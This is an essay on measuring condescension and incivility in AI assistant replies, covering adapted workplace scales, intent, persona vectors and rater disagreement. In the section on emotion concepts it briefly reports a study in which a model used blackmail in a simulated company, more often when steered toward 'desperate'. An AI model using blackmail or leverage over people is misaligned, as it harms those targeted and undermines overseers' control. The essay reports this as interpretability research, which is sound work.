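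No version for chatbots or robots seems to have become established. The table below is an untested proposal for the second approach. It covers all seven WIS items, with one double-barrelled item split in two, and a selection from the other scales. For the UWBQ, it uses factors instead of single items. "Cyber" is Lim and Teo's scale, and "E-mail" is the one by McCarthy and colleagues, including an item they dropped.

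| Item or factor | Scale | Counterpart in an assistant's conduct | Visible in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put you down or was condescending | WIS | Explains what the user has shown they know, or soothes distress they have not expressed | One reply, with the request |
| Did not listen or showed no interest in your opinion | WIS | Overlooks a condition the user stated, or brushes their view aside | One reply, with the request |
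| Made demeaning or derogatory remarks | WIS | Insults or belittles the user | One reply |
| Addressed you unprofessionally | WIS | Uses pet names, slang or a therapist's manner that the user did not invite | One reply, with the request |
| Ignored you | WIS | Passes over part of a message without comment | One reply, with the request |
| Excluded you from camaraderie | WIS | None | Not at all |
| Doubted your judgment on a matter you were responsible for | WIS | Second-guesses a decision that is the user's to make, without giving a relevant reason | One reply, with the request |
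| Tried to draw you into an unwanted discussion of personal matters | WIS | Turns a practical question into a conversation about the user's feelings or private life | One reply, with the request |
| Replied but did not answer your question | Cyber | Writes at length and leaves the question unanswered | One reply, with the request |
| Did not reply | Cyber | None, since assistants answer almost every message | Not at all |
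| Inserted sarcastic comments | Cyber | Makes sarcastic asides | One reply |
| Used an accusatory tone | E-mail | Blames the user for a misunderstanding | The conversation so far |
| Replied without reading your message carefully | E-mail (dropped) | Asks for information the user has already given | The conversation so far |
| Exclusion | UWBQ | Gives some users less information or help than others | Many replies |
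| Invasion of privacy | UWBQ | Brings up details from earlier conversations that the user did not expect to see again | Many replies |
| Gossip | UWBQ | None in ordinary use | Not at all |

The items on gossip and exclusion from camaraderie don't carry over to assistant replies because they assume a group. A colleague who gossips damages someone's standing with other people, but an assistant in a private conversation has no such audience. The items could apply to an assistant that takes part in a team's group chat.

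Raters can score only two of the sixteen rows from the reply alone, and toxicity classifiers already detect one of those, insults. For nearly all the others, raters need at least the user's request. An evaluation that shows raters isolated replies, as Jigsaw did with comments, would therefore miss most of what the incivility scales could add.

Another problem is that several of the items that transfer most easily are weaker evidence of disregard from an assistant than from a colleague. A colleague who answers an e-mail without addressing the question was surely able to read it, so the natural explanation is that they didn't care enough to. When an assistant does the same, the model more likely made a mistake. If these items went into a single total, a more accurate model would score as more respectful even if its tone had not changed. Reporting inattention separately from condescension would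 be safer, and it also fits the break that McCarthy and colleagues found between passive and active items.

It is still worth recording, because a user may feel ignored whatever the cause. In the Swedish company, the item about not listening was the most frequently reported of the seven.

### The three example replies

The reassurance reply could count under two or three items. "You're not broken" soothes distress the user hadn't expressed, which counts as condescension in the table. It also sounds somewhat like a therapist. The item about personal matters is harder to apply. The user asked why they couldn't find love, so the subject was personal from the start, but they asked about San Francisco, not their own worth. Only the user could say whether they wanted to discuss their worth.

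The score for "As I already explained" depends on whether the assistant had named the menu. If it had, a rater might mark the phrase as mildly condescending or accusatory, or not mark it at all. If it hadn't, the items about an accusatory tone and careless reading both apply. The checklist does better here than a classifier trained on wording because it requires raters to look at the conversation before deciding.

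The blunt correction breaks none of the seven WIS items. The item about doubting someone's judgment doesn't apply, because it concerns matters the person is responsible for, and the user isn't responsible for whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. On the e-mail scale, however, the blunt correction would probably score worse than the reassurance reply, because it is brisk and omits pleasantries, while the reassurance reply does neither. So the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two replies before any rater judges them.

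### From months of experience to a single reply

A WIS score describes what one person has experienced over a year or more, whereas a rating describes one text, so the two can give very different impressions of the same assistant. Suppose 1% of its replies contain a slight and a user receives ten replies a day for thirty days. The user will receive three slights on average. If slights occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A developer could truthfully report that 99% of replies were respectful, while a survey found that nearly all regular users had felt slighted that month.

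The 71% figure for public-sector employees is the share who reported incivility over a five-year period. It gives almost no information about how rude a typical exchange was, and it is not comparable to the share of an assistant's replies that raters flag.

Slights from an assistant are unlikely to be independent of one another. If questions about health or relationships prompt most of the unwanted reassurance, fewer users will encounter it, but those who do will encounter it repeatedly. A random sample of replies gives the right overall rate but hides this pattern. To see it, an evaluator would have to sample users and read many conversations from each.

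With conversation logs, an evaluator can count incidents directly instead of relying on people's memory, as questionnaires do. Jex and Bayne, in *Measurement of Workplace Aggression*, point out that people may struggle to remember incidents from several months ago, and that researchers ask about long periods because many forms of mistreatment are rare. But logs contain only the words, so they can't replace what the WIS records, which is whether somebody noticed a slight and remembered it.

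Asking users to rate each reply immediately may not solve the problem either. Cortina and colleagues argue that because incivility is mild and ambiguous, people may need time to recognise it, as they have to consider the context and how the other person usually behaves. A user who becomes annoyed by a phrase only after seeing it repeatedly will already have passed the point of rating the reply where it first appeared.

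A study could do both by asking users about the past month and having raters score the same users' logs, but the two measures probably wouldn't agree closely. Jex and Bayne cite a study of university clerical staff in which employees' reports of conflict in their jobs correlated at only 0.30 with their supervisors' reports. Users and raters could differ just as much.

Frequency is also a poor guide to severity, and the WIS score doesn't include how much any of the behaviours hurt. An employee whose manager is condescending most of the time but does nothing else on the list scores 4. An employee who gives four different items the lowest rating above "never" also scores 4. Cortina and colleagues acknowledge that the scale cannot distinguish a few behaviours that happen many times from many behaviours that happen a few times.

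Nixon and colleagues asked about severity directly. Employees first said how often they had experienced a type of mistreatment, such as exclusion or verbal aggression, then rated how much it upset them and whether they felt it was meant to harm them. Both questions would be easy to add to a survey of assistant users. Raters could answer similar questions about single replies, though they would be guessing at someone else's reaction.

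The question about harm matters because ambiguous intent is part of the definition of incivility, yet the WIS items don't mention intent. Jex and Bayne note that only the perpetrator really knows whether harm was intended. This omission makes the scale easier to adapt, since a rater can mark a reply as condescending without deciding whether an assistant intends anything. But the score alone can't show whether the intent was ambiguous, and so whether the reply was uncivil in the strict sense.

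Before using the adapted items, researchers could apply the method of Matthews and Ritter by asking people how harmful and how deliberate each kind of conduct would seem if it came from an assistant, then keeping the items with modest ratings. This would probably remove items about demeaning remarks, which a toxicity classifier could look for instead.

### The dispute over overlap

Psychologists also disagree about whether incivility scales measure anything distinct. Hershcovis (2011) compared research on incivility with research on bullying, social undermining and other kinds of mistreatment. Although incivility is supposed to be the mildest, the different kinds had similar correlations with outcomes such as job satisfaction. SIOP, a professional society for organisational psychologists, describes the differences as small or non-existent, so it treats "bullying" and "aggression" as interchangeable.

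This result could mean that mild slights are as harmful as bullying, or that the scales fail to separate the two. Nixon and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation. They note that the WIS has an item about showing little interest in someone's opinion, while a standard bullying questionnaire has one about neglect of someone's opinions or views. Among 361 employed students, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.83, and both correlated at 0.41 with psychological strain. Bullying scores were no more closely related than WIS scores to how upsetting or deliberate people found their mistreatment.

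Nixon and colleagues got a different result when they sorted people by their answers on severity and intent instead. In both the student sample and a sample of 579 nurses, people whose mistreatment was upsetting and seemingly deliberate reported more strain than those whose mistreatment was mild and seemingly unintended. The second group reported no more strain than people who reported no mistreatment, although it differed from them in plans to quit. This suggests that truly low-intensity incivility may do less harm than studies using the WIS imply. However, people who are easily upset will tend to report both more upsetting mistreatment and more strain, which would produce part of the difference on its own.

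Yao and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from a much larger body of data. After correcting for measurement error, they found that different incivility scales correlated with each other at 0.73 and with measures of other mistreatment at 0.24 to 0.63. In 10 of 12 analyses, incivility still predicted outcomes after they controlled for other mistreatment, explaining an additional 1% to 30% of the variance. It explained no additional variance in well-being when they controlled for four other kinds of mistreatment together.

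To fill gaps in the pooled data, Yao and colleagues surveyed 457 British employees about six kinds of mistreatment at once. The case for treating incivility as a distinct construct seems weaker in this survey. They count incivility as adding something in six of nine analyses, but it added at most 3%, and one of the six results narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also fitted a model in which a general tendency to be mistreated lies behind all six kinds. The loadings, which show how closely each kind follows that tendency, were 0.93 for incivility and 0.99 for aggressive behaviour. Their product, about 0.92, is the correlation the model implies between the two. Models that merged incivility with another kind of mistreatment still fitted worse, so incivility was not identical to the others, but people who reported one nearly always reported the other.

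Two kinds of conduct can be highly correlated across people without being the same. A manager who bullies staff probably also interrupts them, so the same employees will report both. *A case for recognizing distinctions among constructs that capture interpersonal mistreatment* (2011) defends most of the separate labels as meaningful. On balance, incivility does seem distinguishable from bullying, but a high WIS score is weak evidence that someone has experienced only incivility.

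For assistants, overlap with bullying is a smaller worry, because people would notice in other ways if an assistant systematically humiliated its users. The more serious risk is that the scale would partly measure ordinary poor quality. An answer that misses the point may be rated as inattentive, and users annoyed by wrong answers may also judge the tone more harshly.

Researchers could apply Yao and colleagues' analysis to this problem. They would score a set of conversations for both disrespect and accuracy, then check whether the disrespect score helps predict which users complain or leave after controlling for accuracy. If it doesn't, the adapted scale is probably just measuring mistakes, which researchers could count more easily without it.

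## Can an assistant be disrespectful if it intends nothing?

Andersson and Pearson define an act as uncivil only if its intent is ambiguous. A colleague who makes a cutting remark either meant to hurt or didn't, but there may be no such fact about an AI assistant. Researchers could drop intent and score only a reply's wording and its effect on people, measure perceived intent by asking people what the reply seems to convey, or look inside the model for a disposition (a stable tendency) to slight users. The choice depends partly on whether disrespect requires an attitude at all, a question philosophers discussed long before chatbots existed.

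### Does disrespect need an attitude behind it?

Suppose someone steps on your toe in a crowded subway. *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show why intent matters. The toe hurts just as much if the stranger did it on purpose, but most people mind more when they learn that. The philosopher P. F. Strawson made a similar point in 1962 about someone who treads on your hand. On this view, people resent disrespect because of the low regard the other person has for them. If a sentence has no regard of any kind behind it, they have nothing to resent, just as people don't feel insulted by a curt error message from a printer.

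The same argument applies to contempt. *Contempt as a Moral Attitude* (Mason, 2003) treats contempt as an attitude towards a person. If that is right and an assistant has no attitudes, it cannot hold anyone in contempt, and its "You're not broken" could at most resemble something a condescending person would write.

One reply is that words have a public meaning, whatever the speaker feels. In the early eighteenth century, Christian Wolff described contempt as the act of letting another person know that you have little respect for them. Samuel Pufendorf, writing earlier, thought a magistrate should make the offender show the victim public signs of respect. A magistrate can compel the signs but not the feeling, so this remedy makes sense only if the outward act was a large part of the wrong. Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) contains a modern version of the idea, in which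 an act can demean someone because of what it means in a particular society, even if the person who did it didn't intend to demean them.

Public meaning seems to require some kind of speaker. If the wind blew "idiot" into the sand, it would not insult the next person to walk by. But an assistant's replies are more like a form letter, because a company trained the model to address users and presents its replies to them as answers.

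Another reply is that people often slight each other through carelessness. Stephen Darwall (1977) described one kind of respect as giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. Someone who lectures a cardiologist on heart disease without first asking what the listener does for a living may fail to show this respect, even without any ill will.

Defenders of the attitude view can answer that carelessness also reveals an attitude, indifference, and that we blame careless people because they could have paid attention. It is unclear whether an assistant could have paid attention, but its developer could have, and a company that knows a phrase grates on users and leaves it in is showing them some disregard. Some users may already reason this way. When participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) explained how responsible they held chatbots for what the chatbots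 did, the most common reason, given by 39%, was that chatbots are only programmed code and lack agency.

Together, these replies to the attitude argument justify calling a sentence disrespectful without settling whether the assistant disrespects anyone, which is enough for scoring wording and effect. "As I already explained" can be a reprimand in English even if the model feels no impatience. The attitude argument still limits the conclusions, because such scores describe only the assistant's replies, not what, if anything, it thinks of its users.

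### How people react to rude machines

Scoring an assistant's wording alone would make little sense if rudeness hurt only when people believed that a person was behind it. Ludlage (2026), in *Does it matter who is rude?*, tested this with 104 people, who each chatted for about four minutes with a language model that was either polite or rude. Ludlage told them they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person. Afterwards, they rated their emotions from 1 to 5.

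| Supposed partner and tone | Negative emotion | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, polite | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Chatbot, rude | 2.65 | 2.64 |
| Human, polite | 1.79 | 1.58 |
| Human, rude | 3.20 | 3.65 |

Rudeness clearly made people feel worse, whether they thought their partner was a human or a chatbot. The partner's supposed identity had no significant effect on negative emotion overall. People were angrier at a rude human than at a rude chatbot, but this finding is tentative. Ludlage tested twelve emotions, and a joint test of all twelve found no significant interaction between tone and identity. Several participants found the rude chatbot funny or "sassy". The rude version also contradicted people more, so some of the irritation may have come from disagreement rather than tone.

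Yam and colleagues studied a harsher case. In their first experiment, a robot supervisor told 179 students that they had done very badly on a football quiz. For some students, the robot had an animated face, an American accent and the name Paul. For the others, it had a blank screen, a mechanical voice and a number instead of a name. Students rated Paul slightly higher on agency, the ability to think and plan (5.41 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). Students who saw more agency in the robot also tended to find it more abusive, with a correlation of 0.29. The students could turn a knob that they were told drained the robot's processing power, and those who found the robot more abusive tended to turn the knob further.

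Students did not find Paul any more abusive than the numbered robot (the correlation between humanlikeness and perceived abuse was −0.01), although Yam and colleagues conclude that making robots humanlike can backfire when the robots deliver criticism. The researchers assigned the robot's appearance at random but could not assign beliefs about its agency, so the link between perceived agency and perceived abuse may only mean that some people readily see minds in machines and also readily take offence. Students also answered the agency questions before they received the criticism, and the questions were about what robots can do in general, so the answers don't show whether anyone thought this robot meant to be hurtful.

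### How much intent people perceive

Measuring perceived intent requires more direct questions. A survey could ask whether a reply conveys a low opinion of the user, and separately whether the assistant seemed to mean it. People may well answer yes to the first question and no to the second. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) divides intent further. The clearest case of a guilty mind combines a desire to cause harm with the knowledge that the act will cause it, and the paper argues that artificial agents can uncontroversially meet some definitions of knowledge. A survey that asks only whether an assistant "intended" to offend leaves people to decide whether that means desire, knowledge or both.

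Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked about intent directly in a study of sexism in hiring, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one experiment, 770 people read about a company where either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that the culprit intended not to hire women averaged 75 for the human and 54 for the algorithm. Outrage averaged 73 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, and the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage.

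An average of 54 is still above the midpoint, so many participants were willing to say that software intended something. Answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points. It is also not settled that people perceive less ill will in machines. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants thought sexism motivated an algorithm more than it motivated a human who did the same thing.

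People also perceive more intent in conduct they dislike. Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, taught 30 people invented stories about real robots, for example that one reports children to the secret police. Participants then rated each robot's behaviour from −50 (mechanistic) to 50 (intentional). The average was −7, slightly towards mechanistic, but robots with bad stories scored about 10 points higher than robots with neutral ones. A rater who dislikes the blunt correction may therefore also rate it as more deliberate. Ratings of intent would then partly measure how much the rater disliked the reply. To separate the two, researchers would also need to ask how unpleasant the reply was.

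Intent may also matter less to people when they judge machines. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to human and machine actions among 5,904 people and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this holds for conversation, users care mainly about the effect of a reply. However, in the experiments on hiring, perceived motive still predicted how outraged people were.

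### Finding a trait direction inside a model

A disposition would be a fact about the model itself, whatever people perceive in it. To look for one, researchers use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these numbers that correspond to traits. Their main traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with impoliteness among several extra ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied the method to impoliteness too, defining it as a rude or hostile tone. For an assistant, the procedure is as follows:

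1. Write pairs of opposite instructions, one telling the model to be impolite and the other telling it to be polite.
2. Have the model answer a set of questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five phrasings, which gives 100 answers for a trait.
3. Have a model judge score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fail on either.
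4. Choose one layer of the network and average its activations over all the words of each remaining answer. Then average the results separately for the impolite and the polite answers.
5. Subtract the polite average from the impolite one. The difference, v, is the trait direction.

Researchers then test the direction by steering, which means adding some of it to the activations while the model answers neutral questions:

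h ← h + c × μ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical size of activations in that layer, and c sets the strength. If the answers become ruder, the direction causally affects rudeness. An evaluator can also measure a reply without changing it by computing h · v / ‖v‖, which is how far the reply's activations extend in the impolite direction.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced such directions through the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the early directions could still steer the finished assistant. Later training on example answers weakened the effect of the impolite direction but not of the other three they studied. They attribute this to the polite tone of the examples. Such training seems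 to partly suppress the model's capacity for rudeness without removing it.

A model can portray snobbery without being disposed to it, though, just as an actor can play a snob without being one. Any model that can write dialogue for a snob probably has some internal representation of snobbery. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe a persona as a "behavioral disposition", but they extract it from text that the model wrote on request. Better evidence of a disposition would be that the direction is active when ordinary users ask ordinary questions, and that turning it down removes slights from the replies.

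The impolite direction is also a poor match for subtle disrespect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose impoliteness partly because it is a clear violation that is easy to evaluate, whereas low-intensity disrespect is by definition hard to evaluate. The reassurance reply would probably score low because its wording is gentle. Researchers could build a separate direction from condescending and respectful answers, but it would depend on what the judge in step 3 counts as condescending. The impolite direction's discriminant validity is also uncertain, because it changed in parallel with the evil direction during pretraining and the two may overlap.

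### Emotion concepts and attitudes

Later work studied states closer to attitudes. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that there were 171 of them and that they affected behaviour. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened "desperate" and weakened "calm", the rate rose to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0%. They call these states functional emotions, without claiming that Claude feels anything.

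Reading such a representation is weaker evidence than steering with it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the reading part of the work with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging these vectors over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even when the writer had avoided naming it. A "contempt" reading could therefore reflect words that tend to accompany contempt. The paper did not test the steering results.

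It can also be unclear whose emotion a representation concerns. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), Claude has separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other party, and the current speaker's overlap with those extracted from stories about third parties. If a user asks for help with a scornful character in a novel, a contempt direction might be active without any contempt for the user.

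Goldenberg and Gross argue that even the steering results don't show emotion. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while, but in Claude they see only learned concepts that influence its output. Their argument relies partly on the network's fixed structure. That part seems hasty, because a language model's attention depends on its activations, which steering changes. But their standard for emotion is useful, and it doesn't require a biological body.

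By a similar standard, contempt would have to concern this particular user, last through the conversation, and affect things like how carefully the assistant reads their messages or whether it believes them. An impolite direction shows none of this. It could be active in a roast that the user asked for and inactive in a courteous reply that treats the user as a fool.

### Which approach suits which purpose

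Scoring replies by their wording and effect is suited to estimating how common slights are and to routine comparisons, such as whether a new model slights users less often than the old one. Outsiders can repeat the scoring because it requires only conversations and people to judge them. A developer could use the scores to report that 3% of replies were condescending by stated criteria, but not that the assistant looks down on its users.

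Questions about perceived intent are better for explaining reactions, such as why one user laughs at a remark that makes another cancel a subscription. Researchers also need these questions if they want to claim they measured incivility in the strict sense.

Activation measures are most useful to developers and to researchers who work with open models. If an update makes replies more patronising, a validated direction could help them find the change and test a fix before release. To validate the direction, they would still have to ask people which replies are patronising.

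## What does it mean when raters disagree about a reply?

Suppose ten raters score two replies for disrespect, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). All ten give the first reply a 2. Five give the second reply a 0 and five give it a 4. Both replies average 2, but the first is mildly rude to everyone, while the second offends half the panel and doesn't bother the rest.

| Summary | First reply | Second reply |
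|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, where 2 or more counts as disrespectful | Disrespectful, 10 to 0 | Tie, 5 to 5 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Label distribution | 100% at 2 | 50% at 0, 50% at 4 |

An eleventh rater would break the tie, and the dataset would then label the second reply either respectful or disrespectful, depending on whom the researchers recruited. The dataset would show the split only if it included the label distribution, which is the full spread of the raters' answers.

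A useful distribution requires many raters. If half of all people would object to the second reply, three raters picked at random will be unanimous one time in four, and five raters one time in sixteen. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation projects use three to five raters. Aroyo and colleagues took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They had 123 Americans, varied in age, gender and ethnicity, judge the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. They then discarded 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation.

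A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the questions. By that rule, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and 6% were "unsure". A safety expert had also labelled each conversation, and this label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

Part of that gap may come from majority voting. If 40% of the crowd find a conversation unsafe, the label is still "safe", so the crowd looks more tolerant than many of its members are. The questions also didn't cover condescension, and most users don't set out to provoke an assistant, so the figures don't measure how much people would disagree about ordinary slights.

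### Four sources of disagreement

Raters can disagree because some are careless, the instructions are unclear, people differ in what they find rude, or the text supports more than one reading. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a simpler division by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff into random variation and systematic disagreement. Adding raters tends to average out random errors but doesn't remove systematic disagreement.

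Each source calls for a different check:

| Source | Example | Check | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | A rater clicks at random to finish sooner | Ask the same rater again a few weeks later | The rater's two answers often differ |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody told raters whether curtness counts, so they split over the blunt correction | Define the disputed term and recruit new raters | Disagreement falls for all curt replies |
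| Stable differences | Some people dislike being reassured by a machine | Compare each rater's answers across many replies | The same people object each time |
| Ambiguous text | Raters see "As I already explained" without the earlier message | Show the earlier message, or let raters choose several answers | Disagreement falls, or single raters choose both |

These checks can mislead. Asking a rater the same question twice catches someone who clicks at random but not someone who always clicks 0, since their answers are consistent. Aroyo and colleagues therefore looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Those signs are better grounds for removing a rater than frequent disagreement with the majority, because people with unusual but sincere views may also disagree often.

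Clearer instructions can hide a real difference between raters instead of resolving it. If researchers tell raters that curtness doesn't count, those who find the blunt correction rude will mostly comply and score it 0. The raters then agree on how to apply the rule, but a user who finds the correction rude would still be annoyed.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that combines the repeat check with explanations. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 pairs and wrote a reason for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and reason was valid, including their own. If an annotator rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake. If the other three accept a label they hadn't chosen, the text probably allows both readings. Researchers could do the same with assistant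 replies by asking raters what they found disrespectful and then showing everyone the reasons.

Ambiguity is also distinct from vagueness. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task "ambiguous" when it lacks the context needed to infer what a speaker meant, and "vague" when it relies on a poorly defined concept. Showing raters the earlier message would help them judge "As I already explained", which is ambiguous, but not if they are unsure what "disrespectful" covers.

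### When one rater sees two reasonable answers

Even a single rater may consider several ratings of a reply reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies still make raters choose one rating.

Suppose 100 people judge the reply "As I already explained". Forty think only "respectful" is a reasonable description, twenty think only "disrespectful" is, and forty think both are. If the last forty have to choose one and give the assistant the benefit of the doubt, the result is 80 to 20 for "respectful", even though 60 people thought "disrespectful" was reasonable. The result would be the same if 80 people saw nothing wrong with the reply.

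The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if raters make no mistakes. In its simulations, forced choices also led to lower prevalence estimates than "response sets", in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. A study with yes-or-no questions can get the same information by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters could mark a range.

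This matters more for low-intensity disrespect than for most things people rate, because the definition of incivility includes ambiguous intent. A rater who says the reassurance reply could be kind or condescending may have understood it better than one who confidently chooses one reading.

### What an agreement score leaves out

Researchers usually summarise disagreement in one number, often Krippendorff's alpha. To calculate it, they divide the average difference between raters' scores for the same reply by the average difference between pairs of scores picked at random from the whole dataset, then subtract the result from 1. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that scores for the same reply differ as much as scores picked at random, and a negative value means they differ even more. Unlike the basic form of Cohen's kappa, alpha allows any number of raters, missing answers and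 scales on which a 0 is further from a 4 than from a 1. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, which concerns the items of a questionnaire.

A low alpha does not show what caused the disagreement. Suppose one rater scores three replies 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. They agree completely about which reply is worst and by how much, but the second rater is two points stricter. If alpha is calculated from squared differences, as it usually is for numerical scales, it is exactly 0 here. Two people clicking at random would also get an alpha of about 0 on a long list of replies. Researchers should train or replace raters who click at random, but for a strict rater they only need to adjust the scores.

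The choice of replies also affects alpha. For the two replies at the start of this section, alpha is about −0.06, even though the raters agreed perfectly on one of them. Both replies have the same average score, so knowing which reply a score belongs to doesn't help predict it. Alpha would also be low for a random sample from a well-behaved assistant, because nearly all the replies would score close to 0 and even small differences between raters would be large compared with the differences between replies.

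A high alpha doesn't prove that a scale is good either. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments on ten questions. On a question about violence, the models reached an alpha of 0.76, but further analysis showed that the steps between the answer options were out of order, so a higher option didn't reliably mean a more severe comment.

### Raters' attitudes

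To find stable differences between raters, researchers have to know something about them. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group.

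For the anti-Black posts, raters' attitudes predicted their ratings well. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which includes denying that racial inequality exists, rated the posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did people who more strongly supported unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47), while those who more strongly believed that hate speech causes harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53). Black participants found the posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

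A racially balanced panel could therefore still be badly unbalanced in the attitudes that affect its ratings. The study is correlational, and rating racist posts might have changed how people then answered questions about racism. But a second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, found the same links with racist beliefs and belief in the harm of hate speech.

Conservative participants rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but they tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive. Strictness depends partly on what someone is rating, so researchers cannot fully describe a rater with one number.

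For assistant replies, the attitudes that matter are probably different. They might include how much someone values brevity, whether they want a machine to express concern, and how they feel about the company that made it. A study could measure these with a few questions before the rating begins, then check whether the people who object to the reassurance reply are the same people who like the blunt correction.

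### Predicting each rater's answers

If raters differ in stable ways, a program should be able to learn each rater's habits. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hateful or not, with at least three annotators per post. Majority voting is a problem here because two posts with the same offensive phrase can get opposite labels if different annotators saw them.

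Their program used one language model to process the text but had a separate final layer for each annotator. It predicted all 18 answers, then took a vote. Its F1 for the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for an otherwise similar program trained on majority labels. Training took about two minutes longer.

The gain in accuracy is small, and the method needs a lot of data from each person. On a second dataset, with 82 annotators labelling emotions, it did better on only two of six emotions, and many of those annotators had labelled too few texts for the program to learn from. The program was more useful for predicting where people would disagree. On both datasets, the spread of its predicted answers generally matched the annotators' real disagreement better than standard estimates of model uncertainty did. A developer could use such a program to find replies that are likely to split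 users, which a single toxicity score cannot do reliably.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group, which reduces the need for data. This approach worked better than majority voting or modelling every annotator separately. It also suits the second reply at the start of this section, where the raters split into two groups.

Leonardelli and colleagues organised a competition on the same problem in 2025. Fifteen teams worked with four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of answers to each text, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. For numerical scales, the organisers scored the first task by how many points the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. By that measure, the two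 replies in the opening example are 2 points apart, although their means are identical.

The winning system showed a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible, had it predict the next one, and built the distribution of answers from these predictions. On sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6, its distributions were off by 0.75 points on average, compared with 1.17 for always guessing the most common distribution. Individuals were much harder to predict on the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators. The winner got 29% of their answers wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess.

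Annotators' earlier answers helped the winning system far more than their age, gender or other demographic facts did. This is consistent with Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs can matter more than identity, though some teams with smaller models did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether these methods work for new people, as most users of an assistant would be.

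### Separating the reply from the rater

Researchers who want to know about the reply rather than the raters can model where each score comes from. A simple version is

score = reply severity − rater leniency + group term + noise

Reply severity is how disrespectful the reply is after adjusting for who rated it. Rater leniency is how much lower the rater scores replies in general than other raters do. The group term is how much a group of raters differs from everyone else on a certain kind of reply, beyond their general leniency. Noise is whatever remains, including lapses of attention, passing moods and one rater's unusual reading of one reply.

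Suppose a reply containing unrequested reassurance has a severity of 2.0, and a rater's leniency is 0.8. The rater uses assistants all day at work, and such people score unrequested reassurance 0.6 higher than others do. The expected score is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6, or 1.8. If the rater gives the reply a 2, the remaining 0.2 is noise. Asking the rater to score the reply again would help show how much of this noise is a stable reaction to that particular reply, which should recur, and how much is carelessness, which mostly shouldn't.

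In the opening example, if the same ten people rated both replies, differences in general leniency cannot explain the split over the second one. Lenient raters would also have given the first reply lower scores, but all ten gave it a 2. The split must then come from the model's group term or from noise, in the broad sense that includes ambiguity. A group term is the better explanation if the five people who gave a 4 have something in common and similar replies divide the panel the same way.

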